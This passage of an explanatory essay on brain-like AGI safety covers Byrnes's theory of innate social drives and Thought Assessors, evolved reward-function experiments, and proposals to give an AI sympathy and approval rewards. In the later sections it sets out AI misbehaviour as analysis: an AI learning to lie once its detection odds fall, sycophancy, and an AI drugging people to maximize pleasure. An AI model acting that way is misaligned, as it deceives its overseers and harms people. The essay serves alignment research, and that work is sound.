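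Byrnes makes the stronger claim that every human motive ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, including the desire for friendship or justice. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his January 2026 update, defends this partly by analogy with MuZero, a game-playing program that plans and learns from rewards. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. By this argument, a cortex that only learned to predict its sensory input could know a great deal about the world but would have no motives.

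These arguments make it likely that people need some innate reward, but they don't show that any innate reward is social. A child might come to value approval only because approving adults feed her, just as the ice-cream van's jingle became valuable. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives reasons to think that the desire for admiration is innate. Children want admiration very early, even when it gets them nothing. Adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks thinks highly of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. These observations are suggestive, but people could also learn to want approval from parents and teachers, then come to want it from film stars too.

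### Why a fixed circuit cannot recognize a friend

In Marblestone's example in Asterisk, a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of someone whose work he admires. If the steering subsystem produces this feeling, something has to trigger it, but the steering subsystem has no neurons for "scientist" or "admire". Those concepts are patterns of activity somewhere in his cortex, and another person's cortex would use different patterns. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, gave the general puzzle its name, the symbol grounding problem. It asks how abstract symbols get linked to the things they stand for.

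The genome can make some broad distinctions between cortical signals, for example by routing those from a mainly auditory part of the cortex to a particular circuit. But this is too coarse to explain social feelings. Hearing that one acquaintance finds you attractive can feel completely different from hearing the same about another, even though both involve much the same areas of cortex.

Imprinting in geese is a simpler case. A gosling follows whatever suitable object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector in the brainstem responds to roughly mother-like objects. During those three hours, its signal trains a second circuit to respond to the exact appearance of the object in view, and then the training stops. Because the genome specifies where the second circuit sends its output,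 it can connect that output to a reward for staying close without specifying what the mother looks like.

A commenter on the post objected that if the cortex's representation of the mother changes as the gosling learns, the second circuit would still respond to the old pattern. Byrnes replied that he wasn't sure this happens, and doubted the brain could correct for it directly, because nothing independent would be left to indicate which object was the mother. If the circuit trained itself on its own confident guesses, it might keep up with the changes or drift towards responding to noise.

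### How a Thought Assessor could learn what is funny

The second circuit in the gosling is what Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor. Each one receives signals from many cortical neurons and learns to predict one innate reaction. Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and nearby structures. One would predict how good or bad a thought is overall, and others would predict goosebumps, crying or flight.

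Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal of play. Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers it when there are mild signs of danger but no reason to think the danger is serious, as when someone tickles a baby.

Suppose an uncle wiggles his fingers and then tickles a baby on a sofa. Her cortex has one pattern for the fingers and another for the sofa, and the connections from both to the laughter assessor start at 0. She laughs, so the correct output is 1 and the error is 1. If each active connection changes by a quarter of the error, both rise to 0.25. The next day she sits on the sofa and nobody tickles her. The assessor predicts 0.25, the correct output is 0, and the sofa's connection falls to about 0.19. If the wiggling fingers always lead to tickling and the sofa alone never does, the fingers' connection will settle at 1 and the sofa's at 0.

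The prediction can then trigger the reaction itself, so the baby giggles when the fingers start to wiggle across the room. Years later, her cortex will have patterns for teasing and for stories about narrow escapes, and the same assessor can learn to respond to them. The steering subsystem doesn't need a concept of an uncle or a joke, because it receives only a signal on a line that means "laugh".

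When a prediction by itself triggers the reaction it predicts, a mistaken association would never fade. If the baby laughs only because the assessor predicted laughter, the prediction was correct and the error is 0. The steering subsystem therefore needs some way to override the assessor. In Byrnes's account of why toddlers fear strangers, a brainstem circuit ends the fear if the toddler has been frightened for a while and nothing bad has happened, and the assessor learns from the correction. Each innate reaction would need a similar check.

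According to Marblestone, researchers studying tickled rats have found laughter circuits of the kind Byrnes describes, which supports the innate part of the theory. The learned part, an assessor that connects new concepts to those circuits, is still a hypothesis, and Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

### What researchers have found below the cortex

Some innate social drives have identifiable circuits. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that contribute to an unpleasant state resembling loneliness, which makes an isolated mouse seek company and interact more when reunited with other mice. This looks like the homeostatic rewards in Keramati and Gutkin's model, with company in place of water. A circuit that stayed active throughout isolation would also be evidence that being alone is itself unpleasant,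 and choices and dopamine errors can't provide that kind of evidence.

David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit in a different group of hypothalamic neurons that controls mating by combining the animal's level of drive with social contact. Other groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control aggression and parenting.

This is good evidence that mammals have innate social drives and that some depend on small, specific groups of cells. It is much weaker evidence about how these drives reach learned concepts such as "friend". A mouse can detect another mouse by smell and touch, so these circuits could work without any Thought Assessor. Human evidence is also scarce, because the hypothalamus is too small and deep for ordinary brain scanners to show clearly.

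Brain cell atlases, which sort cells into types largely by which genes each cell uses, offer broader evidence. Marblestone cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory well, because a general-purpose learner can be built from a few kinds of parts, while a collection of specialized drives would need many. But the same regions also control breathing, body temperature and sleep, which could require many cell types even if social drives required few. The atlas doesn't show how many of the types are involved in reward.

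### The tutor's song

Songbirds are the best-understood example of animals that reward themselves according to something they have learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. As it practises, its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals are suppressed and the song stops changing.

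Two birds with identical genes and different tutors would therefore find different notes rewarding. A researcher who described the reward as a function of sound would get a different function for each bird. The birds share something closer to a rule to match the tutor's song and to stop correcting errors during courtship. If human social rewards work similarly, copying them would require recovering both the rule and the learning process that determines what it rewards, because a list of situations that one adult finds rewarding would also reflect that person's history.

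Marblestone interprets the bird's stored song as something like a Thought Assessor. The recordings partly support this, because they show a dopamine signal that depends on a learned standard, but they don't show that the standard came from a circuit that learned to predict an innate reaction. Songbirds also have brain regions specialized for song, so the genome can determine roughly where the comparison takes place. Nothing comparable is known for human concepts such as "colleague", and comparing two sounds is much easier than recognizing respect.

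### From noticing people to caring about them

Shame and compassion need an extra step because they depend on what somebody else feels. Byrnes posted his account of this step in 2024 as *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and released a preprint version in May 2026. He is confident about Thought Assessors and fairly confident about how the brain could detect another person's feelings. He calls his closing account of specific social drives much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

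Byrnes thinks innate detectors for faces, voices and the way people move all activate one signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A Thought Assessor learns to predict this flag, so the flag can also turn on when someone thinks about a person who isn't there.

The brain then needs a signal for what that person feels. Byrnes proposes that it reuses the assessors that learned from its own feelings. Suppose a man has been punched in the stomach, and his cringe assessor has learned connections of 0.5 from the pattern for "stomach punch" and 0.5 from the pattern for "me". When he sees a stranger get punched, only the first pattern is active, so the assessor produces a weaker cringe of 0.5. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, which is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second.

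Ordinary learning would eliminate this signal. When the man watches the stranger get punched, his own stomach is fine, so the correct output is 0. After enough examples, the connections would settle at 1/3 for "stomach punch", 2/3 for "me" and −1/3 for "him". A punch to his own stomach would still produce a full cringe (1/3 + 2/3 = 1), but a punch to the stranger's would produce none (1/3 − 1/3 = 0). Byrnes therefore proposes that the steering subsystem switches off learning in these assessors whenever the man isn't paying attention to his own body.

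The steering subsystem would also control that attention. When a spider appears, it pulls attention away from any daydream, so that the fright becomes associated with the spider. When a person appears, it briefly withdraws attention from the body's own sensations, and the cortical patterns for feelings then settle on whatever fits the person in view. In Byrnes's example of a tyrannical boss named Zoe, one assessor uses visual patterns and learns to associate Zoe's arrival with her employee's stress. Another uses patterns for bodily feelings and responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. The steering subsystem receives both signals and can treat them differently.

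Byrnes draws the resulting drive as a circuit diagram, which amounts roughly to this formula:

$$r = f \times a \times p$$

Here *p* is how pleased the other person seems, from negative to positive, *a* is how much the encounter arouses the observer, raising heart rate and sharpening attention, and *f* is positive for friends and negative for enemies.

The formula also produces a desire for admiration, without any additional circuit. Suppose a girl's father seems equally pleased (*p* = 0.8) when he watches football and when he turns to look at her. She regards him as a friend (*f* = 1), but her arousal is 0.1 when she notices him watching football and 0.9 when he meets her eyes. The rewards are 0.08 and 0.72, so she learns mainly to seek situations in which he is pleased with her. Byrnes has since developed the two drives separately, under the names Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

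### Can one circuit produce both pity and gloating?

Perceiving that someone is in pain can produce pity for a friend or gloating over a rival. A circuit whose only input was the other person's pain could not produce both, so Byrnes includes a friend-or-enemy term. If a person seems to be suffering (*p* = −0.5) and arousal is 0.8, the reward is −0.4 for a friend and +0.4 for an enemy.

This leaves *f* to be explained. Byrnes leaves its calculation mostly to other instincts that he has not yet described. He suggests that people shift towards "friend" if good things tend to happen around them, such as someone who provides food when you are hungry. That is a reasonable start, but some ordinary cases don't fit. Someone whose friend wins a prize they both wanted may feel glad and miserable at once, while the formula gives only gladness. Byrnes now suspects that envy is frustrated desire, not a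 social instinct. A child who sees another child's juice box thinks vividly about juice that she can't have, just as she would in front of an empty shop shelf. That would explain the misery over the prize. The pity people sometimes feel for an enemy in hospital would remain unexplained, unless *f* can change quickly or another circuit is involved.

If theorists can adjust *f* to suit each case, the formula fits any reaction, just as any reward can fit a mouse's choices when its planner is unknown. Avoiding this requires measuring *f* separately. Byrnes expects *f* to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness in the hypothalamus, so experimenters could in principle look for them. For an AI designer, *f* is probably the most dangerous part to get wrong, since the same circuit produces both compassion and enjoyment of others' suffering.

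In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, a recorded Foresight Institute talk, Byrnes says he has no good explanation yet for the desire for revenge or the sense of fairness, and that the answers must be "far more convoluted than anything I've seen in the literature". He doesn't claim that two or three circuits would be enough. Each circuit may be fairly simple, but nobody knows how many there are or how they interact.

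### How much of the cortex starts out useless

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, think the cortex contains innate modules for particular problems. If the cortex had an inborn module for recognizing friends, the genome could connect it to a reward, and the grounding problem would be much smaller.

Studies of newborns could help to settle this, but they are hard to interpret. Some researchers argue that the brainstem controls newborns' movements and that the cortex takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. By contrast, several well-known books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, which would suggest sophisticated innate abilities. But newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so this may just be what they do when something interests them. Age matters too, because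 a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

Byrnes also argues from the number of cells that the genome can't list every connection in the human cerebellum. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and the cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, small neurons that mix incoming signals. That leaves less than 0.16 bits per granule cell. If the mixing is random at a small scale, nothing downstream can use the result without learning, even if an innate head start would be useful. But a short rule can lay out orderly wiring for any number of cells, so the shortage of bits doesn't prove that the wiring is random. Li and colleagues mapped the fly's mushroom body, which Byrnes cites as a similar case, and found that its wiring is partly regular.

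Byrnes says the largest source of his confidence in the assumption is that it keeps leading him to explanations he finds satisfying. This is weak evidence for anyone else, since he chose the questions and judged the answers.

The theory needs only a weaker version of this claim. Even if the cortex had an inborn preference for edges or faces, a person would still have to learn who their friends are and what a scientist is. The grounding problem would remain for every concept that evolution could not have built in. Byrnes admits that the problem might have no solution within his framework, in which case the framework would be wrong.

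### Predictions that could fail

Experiments could contradict some of the theory's predictions. If the cortex is useless at birth, no newborn should show a useful, unlearned behaviour that depends on it. To confirm an exception, researchers would have to rule out learning in the womb and show that the behaviour depends on the cortex.

Another prediction is that social instincts can respond to what other people feel but not directly to what they see or think. For example, the steering subsystem could not use the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. This bold claim would be hard to refute, because Byrnes could classify apparent exceptions as sensory detectors. He already does this with his proposed innate detector for eye contact, which responds to where someone is looking.

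He also predicts that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion. He reasons that only strong signals like eye contact would activate the circuit in these people, and such signals occur when the other person is thinking about them. He has not checked this and does not consider it a strong prediction.

Existing experiments on rats don't clearly test the circuit. In one, rats in a T-shaped maze chose the arm that helped another rat. In another, rats freed trapped rats, but only when they felt friendly towards them. The second result looks a lot like the effect of the friend-or-enemy term. Byrnes points out, however, that rats may simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, without simulating its feelings. The full circuit, unlike a purely compassionate one, would also predict that rats go out of their way to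 spite other rats, and he has found no evidence of this.

The most direct test would be anatomical. Byrnes suggests finding one of the innate detectors for members of the same species, tracing where its neurons send their output, and studying each target as a candidate for the flag. The flag should respond to the sight, sound and smell of another animal, and also to the mere expectation of company. A failed search would be only weak evidence against the flag's existence, because Byrnes guesses that it is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus but lists several other possible locations.

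## What evolution selected as reward

Byrnes looks for innate drives in the circuits of living brains. The roadmap's last route is to start with drives that many species share and work out why they would have evolved. This could help where behaviour and dopamine are consistent with several possible rewards. For example, a mouse that enjoys being in the middle of corridors may act like a mouse that only wants water, but it is hard to see how liking corridors would have helped the first mouse's ancestors. This reasoning is risky, though, because selection favours a reward for the behaviour it produces in a particular kind of learner, and a useful reward can look strange.

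### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the evolutionary question into a search. They start with a learner, a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function that scores its whole life, for instance by counting offspring. To test a reward function, they give it to a newborn learner, put the learner in a random environment, let it live out its life and work out its fitness. They repeat this in many environments and look for the reward function with the highest average:

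$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right], \qquad h \sim A(r) \text{ living in a random environment}$$

Here *A*(*r*) is the learner with reward function *r*, *h* is the history of its life, and *F* is the fitness function.

The learner never observes its fitness and is trained only on its rewards. The search over rewards captures what is true in every environment, such as the fact that water exists somewhere, and each learner has to find where the water is in its own environment.

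In the experiments, rewarding fitness itself, for example with a reward of 1 for every offspring, produced less fit learners than some other rewards did.

### A bird that cannot see its food

Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it from any other square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. A life lasts 10,000 steps, and fitness is the number of worms eaten. The bird plans its moves with a model it learns from experience, but the model takes into account only what the bird currently senses, so the bird can't remember which corridors it has just checked.

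The candidate rewards combined eating with novelty:

$$r = \beta_{\text{eat}} \cdot \text{ate} + \beta_{\text{new}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The first term counts only when the bird has just eaten. In the second term, *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so the bracket is 0 if that was one step ago and 0.9 if it was ten steps ago. The results are averages over 200 simulated environments.

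| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its life. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, so it waited at the end of the corridor where it had just eaten. The next worm always appeared in another corridor. The novelty reward kept the bird visiting all three corridors even though its model was wrong about where the worms were.

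The best reward function gives the bird 0.89 for an action it hasn't taken for ten steps, about six times what it gives for eating a worm. Someone who recovered this function perfectly would conclude that the bird mainly wants variety, although the search selected the function only for how much it led the bird to eat.

The result partly reflects the researchers' choices. They expected exploration to help, so they included the novelty term, and the search couldn't have found it otherwise. But the result clearly shows that rewarding an agent for fitness itself can be a poor way to increase its fitness.

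### Why fitness makes a poor reward

A reward for fitness would be enough if the bird could sense everything relevant and live long enough to learn the best behaviour, but animals have short lives and limited knowledge. Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who similarly argue that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only as many descendants as possible, while a person who doesn't is better off also wanting food and sex.

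Another of their experiments shows how a reward for play could help. An agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at once, before the prey escaped. During the first half of its life (10,000 steps), the boxes were empty. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tested gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 in other situations. Agents with this reward opened the empty boxes anyway, so they were ready when the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes contained food.

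Unlike potential-based shaping, the novelty reward changes the bird's behaviour throughout its life. But shaping can speed up learning, so evolution might favour a shaped reward too. It could therefore make sense for the mouse to like corridors, if liking them helped its ancestors find water sooner.

The strength of a drive matters as much as its presence. In the 2009 study, food and water were in different corners of a grid. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one made thirst unpleasant. Fitness peaked when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry alone. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, agents drank so much that they ate too little. A list of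 an animal's drives would therefore be incomplete without their strengths.

The best reward also depends on the learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), argue that well-designed rewards can make up for an agent's limitations. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would have much less use for the novelty reward, and might waste time pursuing it. If evolution set the strength of human curiosity or caution to suit human memory and lifespans, the same drives could be too strong or too weak for a different learner.

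### Drives shared by mammals

Researchers can compare living species to find out which drives are old. If young dogs and young humans both become distressed when separated from a parent, their common ancestor may have done so too. The two species might instead have evolved the reaction separately, but that is less likely if it depends on the same structures in both brains.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven list seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Most have a rough location. Fear, for example, involves parts of the amygdala and hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain. Care involves the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin, while play is harder to locate. Panksepp and Biven place the basic circuits below the cortex, where species differ less than in the cortex. This fits Byrnes's steering subsystem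 and the number of cell types in those regions of the mouse brain.

Comparing species can show that humans probably inherited a care system, but it provides much less evidence about how strong the system is, what triggers it in people, or how far it extends beyond one's own children. It also can't reveal a drive that only humans have. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) mentions group affiliation, storytelling and gift giving as examples of human social behaviour that may elaborate on the shared systems, but if one of them depends on its own innate drive, studying mice won't reveal that drive.

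The evidence for the shared systems is also uneven. Sarma and colleagues call doubts about reproducibility in biology and psychology a key obstacle, and began collecting suggestions for studies worth repeating.

### Can mammalian drives be separated from human values?

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. An AI could start with the mammalian values, use its own cognition in place of ours, and learn the rest from literature, films and the internet. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures would turn out to rest on shared values. For example, if one friend wants Indian food for the spice and another wants Italian for the noodles, a Thai restaurant suits both.

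The restaurant example works because the two friends want different things. Two parents who each want to feed their own child from the same small store of food have the same drive, and it puts them in conflict. Rage is also one of the shared systems, and winning a fight can feel triumphant.

Another of their examples shows how much the mammalian part leaves to experience and culture. A household robot that knows meat is nutritious, but not what a pet means to a family, might cook the dog. A care drive would help only if the robot also learned which animals count as family, and on a farm the same animal can be both companion and food.

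The split plausibly explains where values come from. But the proposal for AI also assumes that one part can be replaced while the others keep working, and two findings count against this. A songbird's innate rule has no song to match without a tutor, and the best reward in the foraging simulation compensated for the learner's faulty model. If human drives similarly compensate for the limits of human cognition, they can't simply be combined with a different kind of mind.

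In 2018 Sarma and colleagues suggested a revised split into reward systems shared by all mammals, reward systems with human-specific elaborations, and the products of human thought about our values. This improves on the first version, which had no clear place for a social drive found only in humans. But it makes the proposal harder to carry out, because comparing species is least informative about the human-specific elaborations.

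Sarma and Hay also suggest that researchers could eventually infer one reward function from videos of people and another from videos of other mammals, then compare them. A difference could still come from how people plan rather than what they want.

Their most defensible claim is that an AI learning human values by watching people, which has to start with some guess, might need fewer examples if that guess is based on mammalian drives. A short list of these drives is also a reasonable candidate for some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

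### Evolving a reward for cooperation

Researchers can't rerun mammalian evolution, but they can evolve rewards in simulation. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) did this with two games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so players who pick everything quickly destroy the orchard. Groups of five players, drawn from a population of 50, played for 1,000 steps at a time.

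Each player earned a reward of 1 per apple plus an extra reward calculated by a tiny neural network. The network's inputs were the apples and penalties that each of the five players had recently received, with an apple counting half as much after about 27 steps. Players learned to act by reinforcement learning, while the reward network's weights evolved.

Without the extra reward, the five players together scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Giving each player its own evolving reward network and mixing players at random left the score at about 0 in Cleanup and raised it only moderately in Harvest, because selection on individual success favoured selfish rewards. Cooperation emerged when all five players in a game shared one reward network and selection acted on that network according to the group's total score. These groups did about as well as players with a hand-designed reward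 that made them dislike inequality. Individual reward networks also worked well if cooperative players met mainly other cooperative players.

The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for players to find other players' success rewarding. The Harvest network was more complex, perhaps because players also had to stop one another from taking too much.

This is good evidence that a reward for other people's success can evolve under selection on groups, and that selection on individuals often won't produce it. It is weaker evidence about how human altruism evolved. The players knew exactly how well the others were doing, whereas a person has to guess from a smile or a frown. Successful players also passed on what they had learned, which animals can't do through their genes. Wang and colleagues suggest that in humans the shared network might represent a cultural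 norm. Their model would work the same way whether genes or customs carried the reward, which makes it harder to separate drives from culture.

### Opposite drives from the same environment

A more recent simulation is closer to biology, because newborns inherit only their reward weights and have to learn all their behaviour. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators. All the animals could starve or reproduce, and prey could also be eaten. Each animal inherited four reward weights, with small random changes, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Prey with a negative weight for seeing predators were, in effect, afraid of them.

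In three of five runs of the same world, each lasting about 500 generations of prey, most prey evolved fear. In the other two, most evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strong attraction to other prey. Both types could also coexist. In one run, a lineage that relied on staying in groups lived alongside one that relied on escaping alone, until the second became more numerous. Prey evolved stronger fear on average when predators were better hunters, so the environment influenced the drives but didn't determine them.

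They then replaced the predators with fixed pits that drained 10 units of energy from an animal, when prey needed about 10 to 20 to survive. In all five runs that avoided extinction, the animals evolved a positive reward for approaching pits rather than the fear that the danger would suggest, probably because uneaten food collected around them. The simulation is simple, but it is a good reason to be wary of inferring human drives from a rough description of life on the savannah. Several sets of drives may suit the same environment, and some apparent dangers may have been worth approaching.

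### Searching for rewards today

Trying every reward function is practical only in tiny worlds, and the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the method as very time-consuming. According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), later researchers instead searched through short programs that generate rewards. Engineers now also use language models to design reward functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) poses nearly the same problem as Singh, Lewis and Barto, which is to find the reward function that produces the agent with the highest score on a fitness function.

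Some researchers would rather reward fitness directly. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tries to construct rewards that an agent can maximize only by maximizing its evolutionary fitness. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for each living relative in proportion to how similar their genotypes are, so a relative with half the same genes would count for 0.5. The bird that wanted only worms is a reason for caution, but agents would receive this reward far more often than the bird found worms, so they may learn from it more easily.

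In engineering, people have to supply the fitness function or a method for choosing one. The 2025 language-model study allows a metric set by a human operator or one determined automatically. If the metric is slightly wrong, a better search will find rewards that exploit the mistake more effectively. Evolution's metric could not be wrong in this way, because whatever left more descendants was fitter by definition. A designer who wants an AI to be kind would need a way to measure kindness before searching for the reward that produces it.

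## Turning human drives into a reward function for an AI

A designer who can't measure kindness could still hand-write a reward function modeled on human drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) works through what the code would have to do. He imagines somebody has already built a powerful AI that learns the way a brain does and pursues its reward with no concern for anyone's welfare. The programmers know this is a problem and ask him what reward function to write instead.

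### Choosing the drives

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the brain's reward function as a list of dozens of innate drives, many of which a designer would leave out. The roadmap would leave out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. Byrnes would leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst, and he sees little use in alignment for lust, play, loneliness or the desire to be feared. He would mainly keep two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way for the friend's feelings about you. A robot nurse with both drives would gain Sympathy Reward when a patient gets good news from home, and Approval Reward when the patient thanks it.

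In Byrnes's theory, the same circuit also produces spite, which a programmer could remove by never letting the friend-or-enemy term go negative. He thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he also thinks people recognize feelings in others by reusing circuits that learned from their own, so an AI that had never felt spite might not recognize it. He suggests that designers may have to leave in a little spite, perhaps only during training. The term also has to be large enough to produce kindness. If a stranger's suffering gives a reward of −0.4 when the term is 1, it gives only −0.004 when the term is 0.01, so the AI would hardly mind the suffering.

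Parental care is another candidate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts". Parents are stronger and know more than their children, yet most use these advantages for the children's benefit. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, a father's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes parenthood as a case in which evolution has partly solved the alignment problem. He says he would usually put his children's interests above his own, even when he would lose more than they gained. He adds that many parents neglect or abuse their children, so the solution isn't reliable.

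Even good parents are an awkward model for an AI. They overrule their children for the children's own good, and they stop mainly because the children grow up, but people would always be like children relative to a superintelligent AI. Parents also favour their own children over other people's, so a designer would still have to specify whom the AI should treat as its child.

A more basic objection is that designers need a standard of good values to choose among drives. If they already have one, it is unclear why they need the brain, and if they don't, they can't choose. The best reply is that judging a drive is much easier than inventing one. Almost anyone can see that a taste for cruelty should be left out, but nobody knows how to write code that makes an AI care about a stranger. The brain could supply the mechanism for each drive, and designers would only have to decide whether to include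 it.

That reply works well for cruelty but less well for drives with mixed effects. Byrnes wants to leave out status-seeking, but by his own account it grows out of Approval Reward, as do following norms and wanting credit for good deeds. A designer can't keep some of these and delete the others, so they must decide whether Approval Reward is worth including with all its effects. That decision does require a view about which values matter most.

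Byrnes also argues that people do ethics by combining reasoning with their social instincts. He thinks that if this process can produce good outcomes in humans, it can do so in an AI that has both, and that if it can't, things will go badly whatever we build. One critic replied that this argument relies on a disputed view of ethics. If there are objective moral truths, an AI's ability to discover and act on them may matter more than its instincts. The critic would prefer to wait until philosophers settle the question, or to find a plan that works either way. Byrnes doubts that waiting is possible because he expects other groups to build the same kind of AI within a year or two, and quite possibly within months, so his argument for copying instincts depends heavily on that forecast.

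### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Programmers usually define rewards in terms of things they can observe, such as a win at chess or a correct answer. Byrnes thinks this is a serious flaw once an AI is clever enough to hide what it does. A programmer can penalize only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose a lie earns the AI a reward of 1 but brings a penalty of 10 if someone notices. With a 20% chance of detection, lying loses 1 on average, and the AI learns to be honest. Once it is skilled enough to bring the chance down to 5%, lying gains 0.5 on average.

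Human social rewards seem to be different, because they also depend on what a person believes. Someone who realizes an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing around him has changed. Fear also depends on beliefs. If a spider were unpleasant only while you could see it, closing your eyes would be enough to end the unpleasantness. Because the thought of the spider is unpleasant too, you have a reason to deal with the spider itself.

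Copying this feature would require the reward function to use information from inside the AI's learned model of the world. Byrnes lists three ingredients in his notes.

The AI needs concepts of human emotions, with labels that the reward code can find. A designer could copy biology by giving the AI human-like emotions and a circuit that learns to connect its internal patterns to them. Or the designer could let the AI watch a great deal of video until it forms a concept such as "embarrassed", then find and label that concept. Programmers could also try to build the concepts by hand. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because the hard part is linking "embarrassed" to every relevant face, tone of voice and situation, and the AI would have to learn those links.

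Byrnes leans towards finding and labelling the concepts. Language models already contain internal representations of emotion concepts that causally influence what they write, so the approach is not far-fetched. However, an AI's concepts will change if it keeps learning, which leaves its designers with a dilemma. If the AI's reactions keep updating on the labels, it may come to care about whatever triggers the labelling system. If the updating stops, its reactions may no longer fit its new understanding of the world. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but thinks designers will probably have to live with one of them.

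The AI also has to use these concepts when it meets people or thinks about them. Here Byrnes would copy the brain fairly closely, with detectors for faces and speech, which engineers can already build, and a small reward for paying attention to people. He would tune the detectors to humans and not to animals, reasoning that an AI that cares about people will treat animals well to the extent that people want it to.

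Finally, these thoughts have to trigger the reward. Watching videos could produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is reacting to the AI. For approval, the AI would talk with live people, who might give it problems and say "great!" when it solved them. Programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts.

This last step resembles the human ratings that companies already use to train language models, and Byrnes asks whether it would just teach sycophancy. He tentatively answers that wanting approval from real people also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, and that designers would have to balance several motives.

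### Caring about the wrong beings

An AI with Sympathy Reward might not sympathize with some people, or it might sympathize with things that have no feelings and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People also differ in what they sympathize with. Some care about the feelings of flies, and some start to care about bees because their friends do.

People also shut others out because ignoring them feels better, and Sympathy Reward could give an AI the same incentive. If thinking about a suffering patient gives a reward of −0.4 and thinking about something else gives 0, the AI can improve its reward by curing the patient or by not thinking about him. Looking away would not be enough, because the reward depends on the AI's thoughts. The proposed reward for paying attention to people would help only if it outweighed the negative reward.

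### Maximizing pleasure

Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward on its own to produce an AI that maximizes pleasure at any cost, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by giving the AI a kind of pride that would make it ashamed to treat people that way. People develop this pride by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. They do it so often that they come to take pride in keeping promises or respecting other people's wishes even when nobody is watching.

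Whether shame would win depends on the strengths of the two drives. Byrnes points out that with extremely strong Sympathy Reward the AI would maximize pleasure, while with extremely weak Sympathy Reward the drive would have no effect. Somewhere in between, he argues, it should matter without overriding everything else. His notes are written as a dialogue here, and the pessimist grants the argument but says it isn't airtight.

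A toy example shows how it could fail. Suppose an AI adds its rewards together, with a weight *w* on sympathy:

- Helping someone who will never find out gives 5*w* and costs 0.5 in effort.
- Helping someone openly gives 5*w* and 3 in pride.
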